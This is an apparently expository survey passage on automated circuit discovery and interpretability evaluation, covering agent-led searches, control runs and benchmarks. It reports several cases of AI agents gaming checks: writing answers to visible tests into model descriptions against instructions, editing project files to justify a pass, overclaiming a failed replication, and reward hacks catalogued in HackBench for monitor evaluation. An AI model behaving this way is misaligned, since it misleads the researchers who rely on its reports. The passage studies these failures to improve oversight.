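As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case of a language-model agent searching for a circuit by directly maximising a faithfulness score. MechRL, by Khadka, maximises one, but it is a trained policy, not a language model. The available evidence comes from agents that optimised other scores and from agents that explained circuits people had already found.

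### Writing the answers into the explanation

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had coding agents invent new kinds of regression model for tables of data. They wanted models that predict well and that another language model can understand from a printed description. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. Edit a Python file that defines how the model fits data, makes predictions and prints its description.
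2. Measure the model's prediction error on 65 datasets and run a set of interpretability tests.
3. Record the idea and its scores in a log, then try to improve on them.

Most runs lasted between 50 and 200 rounds, and nine runs produced 467 new models.

For each interpretability test, a program fits the new model to synthetic data and gives GPT-4o the model's printed description and a question. If the description is y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, GPT-4o might have to give the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 5.97. In other tests, it has to identify which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given output. The score is the share of tests that GPT-4o passes.

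This score measures how well a reader can predict a model's behavior from its description. It involves no ablation, so it isn't a circuit faithfulness score, and tabular regression models are far simpler than language models. The experiment is still relevant because an agent was trying to raise an explanation score and could see how the scoring worked.

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests, showed the agents a random 43, and hid the other 157. They also told the agents to build real models rather than just write in the answers. Some agents wrote in answers anyway. Several models, most of them from a run with Codex at its highest reasoning setting, scored much lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The researchers often found answers to the visible tests in these models' descriptions. Edge Pruning can also overfit to its prompts, but it has no way to write an answer into a circuit.

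After excluding suspect models, which had a large gap between their visible and hidden scores, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores across the remaining 228 models. They conclude that most of the models generalise. That is probably right, but the correlation is inflated, because removing models with a large gap raises it whatever caused the gap. A correlation also can't reveal a drop from visible to hidden score that is the same for every model.

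The best of the new models helped four data-analysis agents on a benchmark of 13 datasets that experts had already analysed. The agents' scores, as graded by GPT-4o, rose by between 8% and 73%.

A printed equation can also be simpler than the predictor it describes. In eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had designed the description separately from the predictor. One of them, HingeEBM, predicts with bent lines but prints a single slope for each input. Suppose a prediction starts at 0 when x = 0, then rises by 1 per unit of x up to x = 5 and by 3 per unit after that. An equation with a slope of 2 matches the predictor at x = 10, where both give 20, but at x = 5 the equation gives 10 and the predictor gives 5.

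A test can catch this only if it takes the right answer from the predictor. Some of the tests did, but others took it from the formula that had generated the synthetic data, so a description that was wrong about the predictor could still pass if it matched the formula. One version of HingeEBM passed 71% of the hidden tests and predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a black-box model that passed 17%. Part of that success probably comes from pairing an accurate predictor with a simplified account of it. Another of the new models, SmartAdditive, limits the simplification by printing a single coefficient only where a straight line fits the learned curve well, and a short table otherwise.

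An agent's prose summary of a circuit can be simplified in the same way, so readers need to know whether the faithfulness score was measured on the circuit or on the summary.

### Pruning a language model to a target score

The closest case to a circuit search is a pruning experiment. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) gave an agent full access to the weights of a small mathematical language model and asked it to zero as many MLP neurons as possible while keeping the model's BLEU score on three types of differential equation within 0.01 of the original. BLEU measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference answer. The agent could test up to 50 candidates on 150 problems.

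A node-level circuit search with zero ablation works in much the same way, but the agent was trying to shrink the model rather than explain it, and BLEU compares answers with a reference instead of with the intact model.

Three runs removed 22%, 15% and 12.5% of the neurons. The two smaller sets came mainly from opposite ends of the network and shared only 86 neurons, whereas random sets of the same sizes would share about 4,700. Both removals passed on two further problem sets that the agent had never seen. Very different removals can therefore meet the same target, as also happens when circuit searches are repeated.

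The 22% set passed on the visible problems but failed on one of the two hidden sets. Even on the visible problems, the share of second-order equations the model solved correctly had fallen from 88% to 72%, while BLEU had hardly changed. The agent had noted the set's narrow margin and suggested a safer 19% version. Koltcov and colleagues also set two other tasks, editing weights and removing whole layers. Across all three tasks, every result that failed on a hidden set had passed on the visible one by less than a single problem adds to the score.

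In the weight-editing task, the agent had to raise BLEU by changing a small number of weights. In all three runs, it worked out that BLEU depends heavily on notation, such as whether the subscript in C₁ is in braces. Its edits changed less than 0.01% of the weights and raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on hidden problems with second-order equations, but the model solved no more of them correctly. When Koltcov and colleagues made one edit 50% stronger, BLEU was still above its original value (0.54 against 0.46), but the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 40%.

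The agent wasn't cheating, because it was doing what the researchers had asked. The gain in BLEU held on new problems, and only a separate check of the mathematics showed that it was in notation. Hidden problems are therefore a limited check, as fresh prompts are for circuits.

The score used for pruning on a different task, classifying emotions, shared a weakness with the logit difference. It measured only which of seven emotion words was most probable and ignored the rest of the vocabulary. One run removed 55% of the neurons and received a passing score on the visible texts. When the pruned model wrote its own answer, it named one of the seven emotions only 7% of the time, compared with 39% before pruning.

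*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the program for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to improve the probe's score. Scores on held-out data lagged behind the scores the search was optimising, and the researchers had to debug this gap before starting longer runs. They attribute part of the improvement to "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to score well on their metric. Picking the best of many circuits overstates its score in the same way.

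### Explaining circuits that are already in the literature

Once a search has found a circuit, someone still has to work out what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 for this job. They gave it the components of six published circuits: IOI in two models, greater-than, acronyms, naming the colour of an object, and tracking which box holds which item. For each component, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as patching a head or checking where it attends, and revised its hypotheses until it settled on one. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

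GPT-5 judged whether each explanation matched the one that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well, but so did a baseline in which Claude explained each component in a single pass from a fixed batch of experimental results. The agent's freedom to choose experiments therefore made little difference to the score. Haklay and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the final answer. The agent had also tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the baseline couldn't do, but this didn't count toward its score.

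The published explanations aren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in the Pythia-160M circuit as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that describes this head accurately may get a lower score because its description doesn't match the published one.

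Memorisation is a more serious problem for this kind of evaluation. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. Claude's ordinary output as the agent gave little sign of this. It never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terminology and still made mistakes. On the box-tracking task, Claude didn't say it knew the published findings, but it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Researchers have explained few circuits in this much detail, so an informed guess can score well.

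To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, they mixed each IOI result with a shuffled copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed until the noise level, α, reached 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the baseline. The fall shows that recall alone can't explain the results, because noise wouldn't have affected recall. The steady accuracy before the fall is harder to interpret, since even 70% noise can leave a clear signal. Suppose a head gives one of ten words 0.9 of its attention and splits the rest equally among the others, with different shuffling for every prompt. At α = 0.7, that word still receives an average of 0.34 across many prompts, while the others receive about 0.07 each. Claude could have found the pattern in the data, or it could have needed only a hint to recall the answer.

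Noise weakens the evidence but doesn't contradict the literature, so a sharper test would swap the results of two heads with different roles. An agent that relies on recall would still give each head its published role, while one that relies on the evidence would give each the other's role.

### Scoring a grouping by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream. After each swap, they measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They define the distance between the heads as the average of the two measurements.

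A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The researchers measure this with the silhouette score, which for a single head is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the head scores 0.33. The score for a grouping is the average over its heads.

They scored five of the six tasks this way. Each system produced fifteen groupings per task, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18.

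| Task | Published grouping | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Box tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

On three of the tasks, the best grouping from at least one system beats the experts' grouping, although neither system beats it on average. Haklay and colleagues suggest that people could use the score to choose among several runs. This would favour whatever raises the score, even where the score is wrong. On acronyms, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of fifteen would average about 0.28, close to the agent's best of 0.30. That best score is poor evidence of how well the agent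 usually does.

A wrong grouping may also score higher than the right one. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, where the rank correlation was only 0.03. This is also one of the tasks on which the agent's best run beat the experts. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little even if the heads do different things, so they may be scored as equivalent. The score also depends only on which heads are grouped together, so a grouping can score well even if its description is wrong.

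### Whether agents test their own hypotheses

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the memorisation problem by using 84 small InterpBench models with built-in circuits. They left out the two IOI models because agents might recall the answer. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis about what it does and tests it with an intervention such as patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total.

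The best version identified the type of role correctly for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common of the five types would have scored 44%. The written descriptions were less accurate, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93% of its code successfully but designed weaker tests. When HyVE ran out of attempts without confirming a hypothesis, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation, so a finished report could contain claims that no experiment had supported.

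Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without the fixed procedure. It performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model, about 77% of the time. We therefore can't tell from a score for task descriptions whether the agent investigated the mechanism.

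Skipping the intervention can lead to the wrong answer in larger models. In a test on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro described seven of the ten components incorrectly. It often described a component as causing the answer when it only contained information about the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between observation and intervention. Their agents searched about 131,000 sparse features in a Gemma model for the one that best represented a concept, such as text in Portuguese. Each agent wrote its own test sentences, looked at which features became active and submitted one. The researchers scored that feature on texts the agent hadn't seen. The best agent scored 92.9 at separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.9 of features chosen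 by experts. When the researchers amplified the feature to make the model write about the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

The agents' tool reported only activations, so they couldn't try amplifying a feature before submitting it. They did best on the property they could measure. The comparison also somewhat favours the experts, because some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for steering. But the tool's limits don't fully explain the agents' results, since Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread the measurements they did have.

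### Rerunning the code and reading the transcript

An agent's report may not match what its code did. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation agent that reads the report, reruns the code and checks whether the findings hold on new models or data. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem.

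Three of the agents' projects show what a reader of the report alone could miss:

- A replication of the IOI study concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit recovered −4.2% of the logit difference. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent repeated a conclusion it remembered from the literature.
- A study of acronyms calculated its circuit's score on the first 20 examples without disclosing this. The reported correlation was 0.66, and the full dataset gave 0.72. The shortcut happened to make the result look worse, but it could as easily have made it look better.
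- A study of unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit. Ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The evaluation agent found 67 of these and 51 others, some of which probably concern repetitive code rather than wrong results. Its verdicts agreed with the human ones more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

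Rerunning an agent's code doesn't necessarily reveal how the agent arrived at it. An agent might try thirty seeds and submit only the best one, and that result would reproduce perfectly. Finding out requires reading the transcript of the agent's work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, which tests whether language models can find reward hacking in such transcripts. It has 169 transcripts from machine-learning research tasks. In 41 of them the agent hacked on its own, and for the other 128 the researchers had a language model insert a hack into an honest transcript. The hacks include training on test data, editing the grader to keep the best seed instead of the average, and reporting the best checkpoint when the task required the final one.

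The median transcript contains 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The monitoring model has to flag the commands that are part of a hack. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged commands that are part of a hack with the share of hack commands that it flags. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100, and six of the eight monitors scored below 53.

Li and colleagues had to insert most of the hacks because agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. A clear instruction seems to help, although some of the agents that Singh and colleagues used wrote in the answers despite being given one. The scores may also overstate how well the monitors detect hacks. A language model picked the candidates for the 41 natural hacks before people checked them, so hacks that are hard for a language model to notice are probably missing. Since every transcript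 contains a hack, the benchmark can't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an agent whose work was entirely honest.

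## Control runs where the right answer is known

Reading a transcript can expose an agent that broke the rules, but a search that follows the rules can still return a circuit that misdescribes the model. To see how often this happens, a researcher can do a control run, which applies the same search to a model or task whose right answer is known. This tests the search procedure rather than any single circuit.

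In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and applied a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks. In its demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights.

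### Scrambled models

Conmy and colleagues ran a control of this kind, which they call a reset network:

1. Permute each layer's query, key and value weights along the head dimension, and permute each MLP's bias terms. The typical size of the activations stays about the same, but the model loses the behaviour.
2. Run the search on the scrambled model, scoring each candidate by its KL divergence from the trained model's output.
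3. Compare score against size for the trained and scrambled models.

The search passes if the circuits it finds in the scrambled model, whatever their size, stay far from the trained model's behaviour, because the scrambled model has no such behaviour to explain. The circuits have to be scored against the trained model's output. If they were scored against the scrambled model's own output, the full scrambled model would score perfectly and the test would be meaningless.

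Conmy and colleagues tried this on a two-layer model that continues repeated text, for example by completing a surname that appeared earlier. ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP (a method that ranks components by gradients) all got much closer to the target in the trained model. But Subnetwork Probing and HISP could also improve the score in the scrambled model with zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing could do so to some extent with resample ablation. The researchers concluded that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

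Zero ablation generally gave lower losses than resampling in both the trained and the scrambled model. Someone who looked only at the trained model could have mistaken the lower losses for an improvement in the search.

They also ran the searches with task-specific scores, such as the logit difference for IOI. In the scrambled models, these scores hardly changed with circuit size, so the searches passed the control. But some small IOI circuits, presumably in the trained model, reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4.1 for the full model. A search can therefore pass this control and still find circuits that exaggerate a behaviour the model does have.

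### Setting a false-discovery baseline

Comparing two curves leaves open how large the gap should be. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve differential equations, sets an explicit threshold. For each equation, it runs the same analysis on five untrained networks and at least fifteen networks trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these networks' results.

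*PhysSAE* rejects a control that is easier to run, which shuffles a concept's values across the points where the researchers measured it. Shuffling destroys the concept's smoothness, so any smooth concept passes easily, and every concept in the study passed.

The same approach works for circuits, but the threshold has to depend on size because larger circuits usually score higher. A researcher can run the search on B scrambled copies of the model and record the best score on each copy at each size. If n of the copies score at least as high as the real model at a given size, then

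p = (1 + n) / (1 + B)

If none of 19 scrambled copies scores as well as the real model, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Each copy needs the same number of random seeds and the same tuning as the real model. If a researcher tunes the search over hundreds of runs on the real model, as Gao and colleagues did, a single run on each scrambled copy would make the baseline far too low.

Besides scrambling every layer, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting one block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. A checkpoint from before the model learned the task is a harder control to beat than random weights, because the model already has many useful features. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) used several kinds of control and, in its strictest test, required a result to beat the highest of the controls' 95th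 percentiles.

Scoring higher on a trained model than on a scrambled one is an easy test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Only the trained model can do the task, so even a poor search should pass this test, which makes failing it much more informative than passing it.

When a language model does the searching, testing it on an untrained network also shows whether it is guessing. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude had to work out from a network's weights what task the network performs. The prompt used the same wording for every network and always let Claude answer that the weights were random. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it was relying on prior expectations. Another control reordered the neurons without changing what the network computes, which should leave Claude's answer unchanged. This control was nearly trivial for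 Claude.

### Compiled programs

Other controls use models that contain a known mechanism. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced the compiler that produced the X-Proportion model. Another of their programs sorts a list of distinct numbers. For 30, 10, 20, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 1, and then moves each number to that position. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

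1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. List the values that each variable could take.
3. Turn each operation into a part of a transformer. Operations at a single position become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own separate directions in the residual stream.
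6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the sorting model, the first attention layer and MLP do the counting, the second attention layer moves the numbers, and the last MLP does nothing. A search passes if it returns exactly the connections the program uses.

With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the reference circuits of two compiled models with an AUC of 1.00 on both. With resampling, its AUC was 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other. The lower scores partly reflect the mismatch that Miller and colleagues found between the reference circuits and resampling.

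Conmy and colleagues also built a tiny transformer by hand. Two of its attention heads supply x and y, both equal to 1, and its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Either head alone is enough to produce the same output. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the second, so it missed half of the mechanism. Subnetwork Probing also found only one head, along with some unnecessary parts, and HISP found neither.

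Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, and no two variables share a direction. They also have no layer normalisation, so control runs on them can't detect a search that uses normalisation to amplify a weak signal.

### Training a model to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic test models by training them to follow a chosen mechanism. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new model, then train the model with three penalties:

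- **Interchange.** Replace a variable in the program with its value on another input, and do the same to the component assigned to it. Penalise the model if its output differs from the program's.
- **Strictness.** Replace the activation of a component that has no assigned step. Penalise the model if it no longer gives the right answer.
- **Behaviour.** Run the model normally and penalise wrong answers.

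The 16 main models were trained until they passed every interchange and strictness check on the validation data. Without the strictness penalty, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output. The finished models' weights are distributed much more like those of normally trained models than the weights of Tracr models are.

The built-in circuit isn't the right answer for every ablation. Components outside it can still contribute a constant, and Gupta and colleagues found that removing some of them with zero ablation changed the output. This may help explain a result from Geng and colleagues, who compared built-in circuits with edited versions of the same size. The score misranked at most 9.3% of pairs on any of ten tasks with resampling, but more than 70% on two of those tasks with zero ablation.

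### How well current searches recover known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five searches on their 16 main models. ACDC recovered edges significantly better than EAP and both the node-masking and edge-masking versions of Subnetwork Probing. A randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen result from the node-masking version about 74% of the time. They found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

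In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three searches on the same 16 models and the IOI model. They measured each search's error as the number of edge changes needed to turn its result into the true circuit.

| Method | Average errors | Share of errors that were missed edges | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 72% | 33.7 |
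| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 75% | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 81% | 16.3 |

CircuitLasso records a model's activations during ordinary runs and uses regression to find which components predict which others. It never ablates anything or computes a faithfulness score, yet in the paper that introduced it, it recovered the known circuits about as well as EAP-IG. That comparison left out learned masks, which optimize the faithfulness score most directly.

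The IOI model may have been much harder than the others, which the averages would obscure. EAP-IG's missed and spurious edges average only 2.19 per model in the breakdown by type, not 2.98. Both figures could be correct if the breakdown covers only the 16 main models and the IOI model alone had about 16 errors.

### Whether success carries over to pretrained models

The evidence so far is discouraging because results on InterpBench differ from earlier comparisons. ACDC clearly beat node-level Subnetwork Probing on InterpBench, but the two had done about equally well at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. EAP did poorly on InterpBench, although the paper that introduced it reported that it outperformed ACDC on pretrained models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training the InterpBench models to pass every check may have made their gradients very small, which would hurt methods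 that rely on gradients at a single point. If so, EAP's poor results may be due to how the researchers trained the test models. The benchmark could also favour methods that cope well with tiny gradients, even if that matters less elsewhere.

*S^3martCirc* (2026) compared search methods on IOI in a pretrained model. Methods that optimise an objective recovered far fewer of the hand-made circuit's components than the paper's own method did, even when they could keep 200 nodes. This could mean that the optimised circuits are wrong, or that the model has other ways to do the task.

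Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue for the second explanation. They searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. A benchmark that accepts only the first circuit would count most of the second circuit's edges as errors.

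Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task. But their search combines learned masks, zero ablation and a task-based goal, and this combination can also construct mechanisms the model doesn't use. Running the same search on scrambled copies of GPT-2 would help show whether the mechanisms were already in the model or were constructed by the search.

InterpBench models probably have much less of this redundancy. The interchange penalty discourages backup routes, because changing an assigned component has to change the output just as the program requires. Each model also performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a search that fails on it can't be trusted on large models. That inference is reasonable for failures unrelated to gradients, but success on a model with a single route is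 weak evidence of how a search handles several.

Researchers who repeatedly tune a search on the same models end up choosing settings that suit those 17 circuits. This makes small differences between methods especially hard to interpret. For example, CircuitLasso and EAP-IG made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 main models and differed by at most one error on the rest. InterpBench now has 69 more models, so researchers could tune on the original models and keep the new ones for a single final test.

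### Checking that the pipeline can detect a difference

Some studies conclude that two circuits work the same way. A pipeline that can't detect differences would reach this conclusion every time, so the finding needs a control in which the mechanisms are known to differ. The pipeline in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* passed such a control on small transformers trained to copy and recall.

Copying and recall are very different, though, so this control doesn't show that the pipeline would detect a subtle difference. The study therefore also estimated the smallest effect it could reliably detect. Depending on the model, its transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the kind of words used to find the circuit. The result is good evidence against large differences between the circuits for rare and common words, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

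### Random subgraphs of equal size

A more common control compares a circuit with random sets of the same number of edges. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for circuit analysis, report the comparison as

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

Nearly any circuit found by search will pass a comparison with random circuits, as Khadka's did, because a random circuit rarely contains all the edges a behaviour depends on. If a behaviour in GPT-2 small depends on a particular chain of four edges, for example, a random set of 500 edges includes the whole chain only about once in 18 million draws.

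Comparing a circuit with random sets gives an enormous z but doesn't help to choose between candidates. If random sets average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a circuit that scores 0.88 has a z of 44 and one that scores 0.90 has a z of 45, but the second could still be the one that follows the wrong rule. Random sets are useful mainly for catching mistakes in the code, or a score so lenient that almost any circuit passes.

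*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a harder comparison for circuits that track whether something is alive. It removed the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, then tried removing 100 random sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200. In every model tested, removing the top 20 did more damage than removing any of the other sets. This is better evidence that the ranking is useful, because the alternative edges also ranked fairly high. But it still compares a full search with the best of 100 random draws.

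A fairer baseline is the score of the best circuit that the same search finds on a control. Both scores then come from the same amount of selection, so the difference between them is better evidence about the model.

### A worked decision

Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that completes a sentence about Leo with "he" and a sentence about Mia with "she". All the numbers below are invented. The score is 1 for a perfect match with the target and 0 for an empty circuit. Before starting, the researcher decides to choose the smallest circuit that scores at least 0.80, provided it beats every control of the same size.

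The first set of controls is 19 scrambled copies of the model, scored against the trained model's output. The second set follows the nonsense pronoun task in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. It keeps the trained model but moves the target probabilities of "he" and "she" to two unrelated words, with a different pair in each of 19 tasks. Every search gets the same number of seeds and the same tuning.

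| Edges | Real task | Best scrambled copy | Best nonsense task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

The researcher should keep the 100-edge circuit. Its score of 0.80 is higher than those of all 19 controls of each kind, so p is 0.05 for each set. The 400-edge circuit has the highest score and easily beats the scrambled copies, but the same search scores 0.95 on a rule that the model doesn't follow. A high score at that size is therefore poor evidence that the model follows the circuit's rule.

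If the best nonsense task had scored 0.85 with 100 edges, the 100-edge circuit would have failed too. The researcher would then need to change the search or the ablation and repeat all the controls, since the old baselines would no longer apply.

The nonsense control is deliberately strict, because a nonsense circuit can reuse the model's real ability to tell male names from female ones. In the 400-edge circuit, the step from gender to "he" or "she" is therefore the most suspect, and the researcher should test it separately in the intact model.

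## Testing a finished explanation on what the search did not see

Control runs show how often a search goes wrong, but a researcher who has chosen one circuit still needs to know whether it describes the model. Checks on a single circuit range from a few extra runs to formal proofs that can take more than an hour for a small image classifier. Most of these checks become less informative once the search can optimise for them, so it helps to keep some out of the search.

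### Prompts that separate rival rules

Several different rules can each fit all the prompts used in a search. An easy test is to write down a rival to the proposed rule, find prompts on which the two disagree, and run the circuit on those prompts. Running the pruned pronoun circuits on same-gender prompts showed that many followed the wrong rule.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* changed its prompts more broadly. Its circuits help a model predict whether a living or non-living noun should follow a phrase like "The bridge was inspected by the". The study then used sentences from another dataset and replaced the common nouns with named entities. The full models still preferred the right kind of completion 84% to 94% of the time, while the circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time.

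GPT-2's circuit scored 5% on a choice between two categories, which means it nearly always picked the wrong one. Missing components could cause this, but so could a constant shift in the ablated model's output. The failure therefore limits what the circuit explains, but it doesn't show that the circuit is wrong about the original task.

This kind of test only rules out rival explanations that someone has thought of. Adding the new prompts to the search still helps, because it removes the reward for following the wrong rule. But the search can then fit those prompts too, so the researcher needs different ones for the final test.

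### Worst-case prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst. For each task, they computed the KL divergence between circuit and model on a million pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts. These are the results when they matched the pairs as the original datasets did, for example by changing only the names in an IOI prompt:

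| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Completing a function's documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit performed well, but the IOI circuit failed badly on some ordinary prompts. In one, Jacob gives a necklace and the right answer is Stephen. The model predicted Stephen, but the circuit ranked Jacob far above Stephen.

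The test itself may have caused part of this failure. The counterfactual for that prompt also mentions a Jacob, so the replacement activations may have favoured his name. Three of the ten worst IOI pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list have the same kind of overlap. They noticed that kisses and necklaces were common among the worst prompts, and suggested that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. But when they paired prompts freely, basketballs appeared as often as kisses in the ten worst cases, so romance may not be the whole explanation.

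Finding the worst case would require testing every possible prompt, but estimating a high percentile takes far fewer. With 1,049 independent prompts, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This holds only for prompts from the same distribution, and only if the search hasn't used the sampled prompts.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose building worst-case scores into circuit searches, but they didn't test the idea. If the search used a fixed list of difficult prompts, it could find a circuit that does well only on those prompts. Looking for new difficult prompts each time the circuit changes would make this harder. Even then, a good worst-case score would show only that the circuit's outputs match the full model's.

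### The model's own mistakes

A faithful circuit should give the wrong answer when the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by separating the prompts the full model gets right from those it gets wrong. On IOI, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts while explaining none of its errors.

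The circuits they tested came close to that. The table shows how often each one made the same choice as the model under mean ablation.

| IOI circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

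All three automated searches used KL divergence, which rewards matching the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. But the model made mistakes on only about 1% of the prompts, so ignoring them had little effect on the score.

The model also tends to choose its wrong answers by a small margin, which any disturbance can reverse. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers chosen by a similar margin. On one set of science questions, this removed the gap. A Llama circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the errors, 80.0% of all correct answers, and only 46.7% of the correct answers with similar margins. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit and ablation they tested.

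Giving errors more weight in the search helped only partly. When errors made up half of the total weight in ACDC's score, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

A second search did better. It started from the hand-made circuit and added heads at particular word positions, with a reward for reproducing errors and a penalty for losing too many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, its 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Under resample ablation, the search's additions also raised agreement on errors, from 40.9% to 60.9%.

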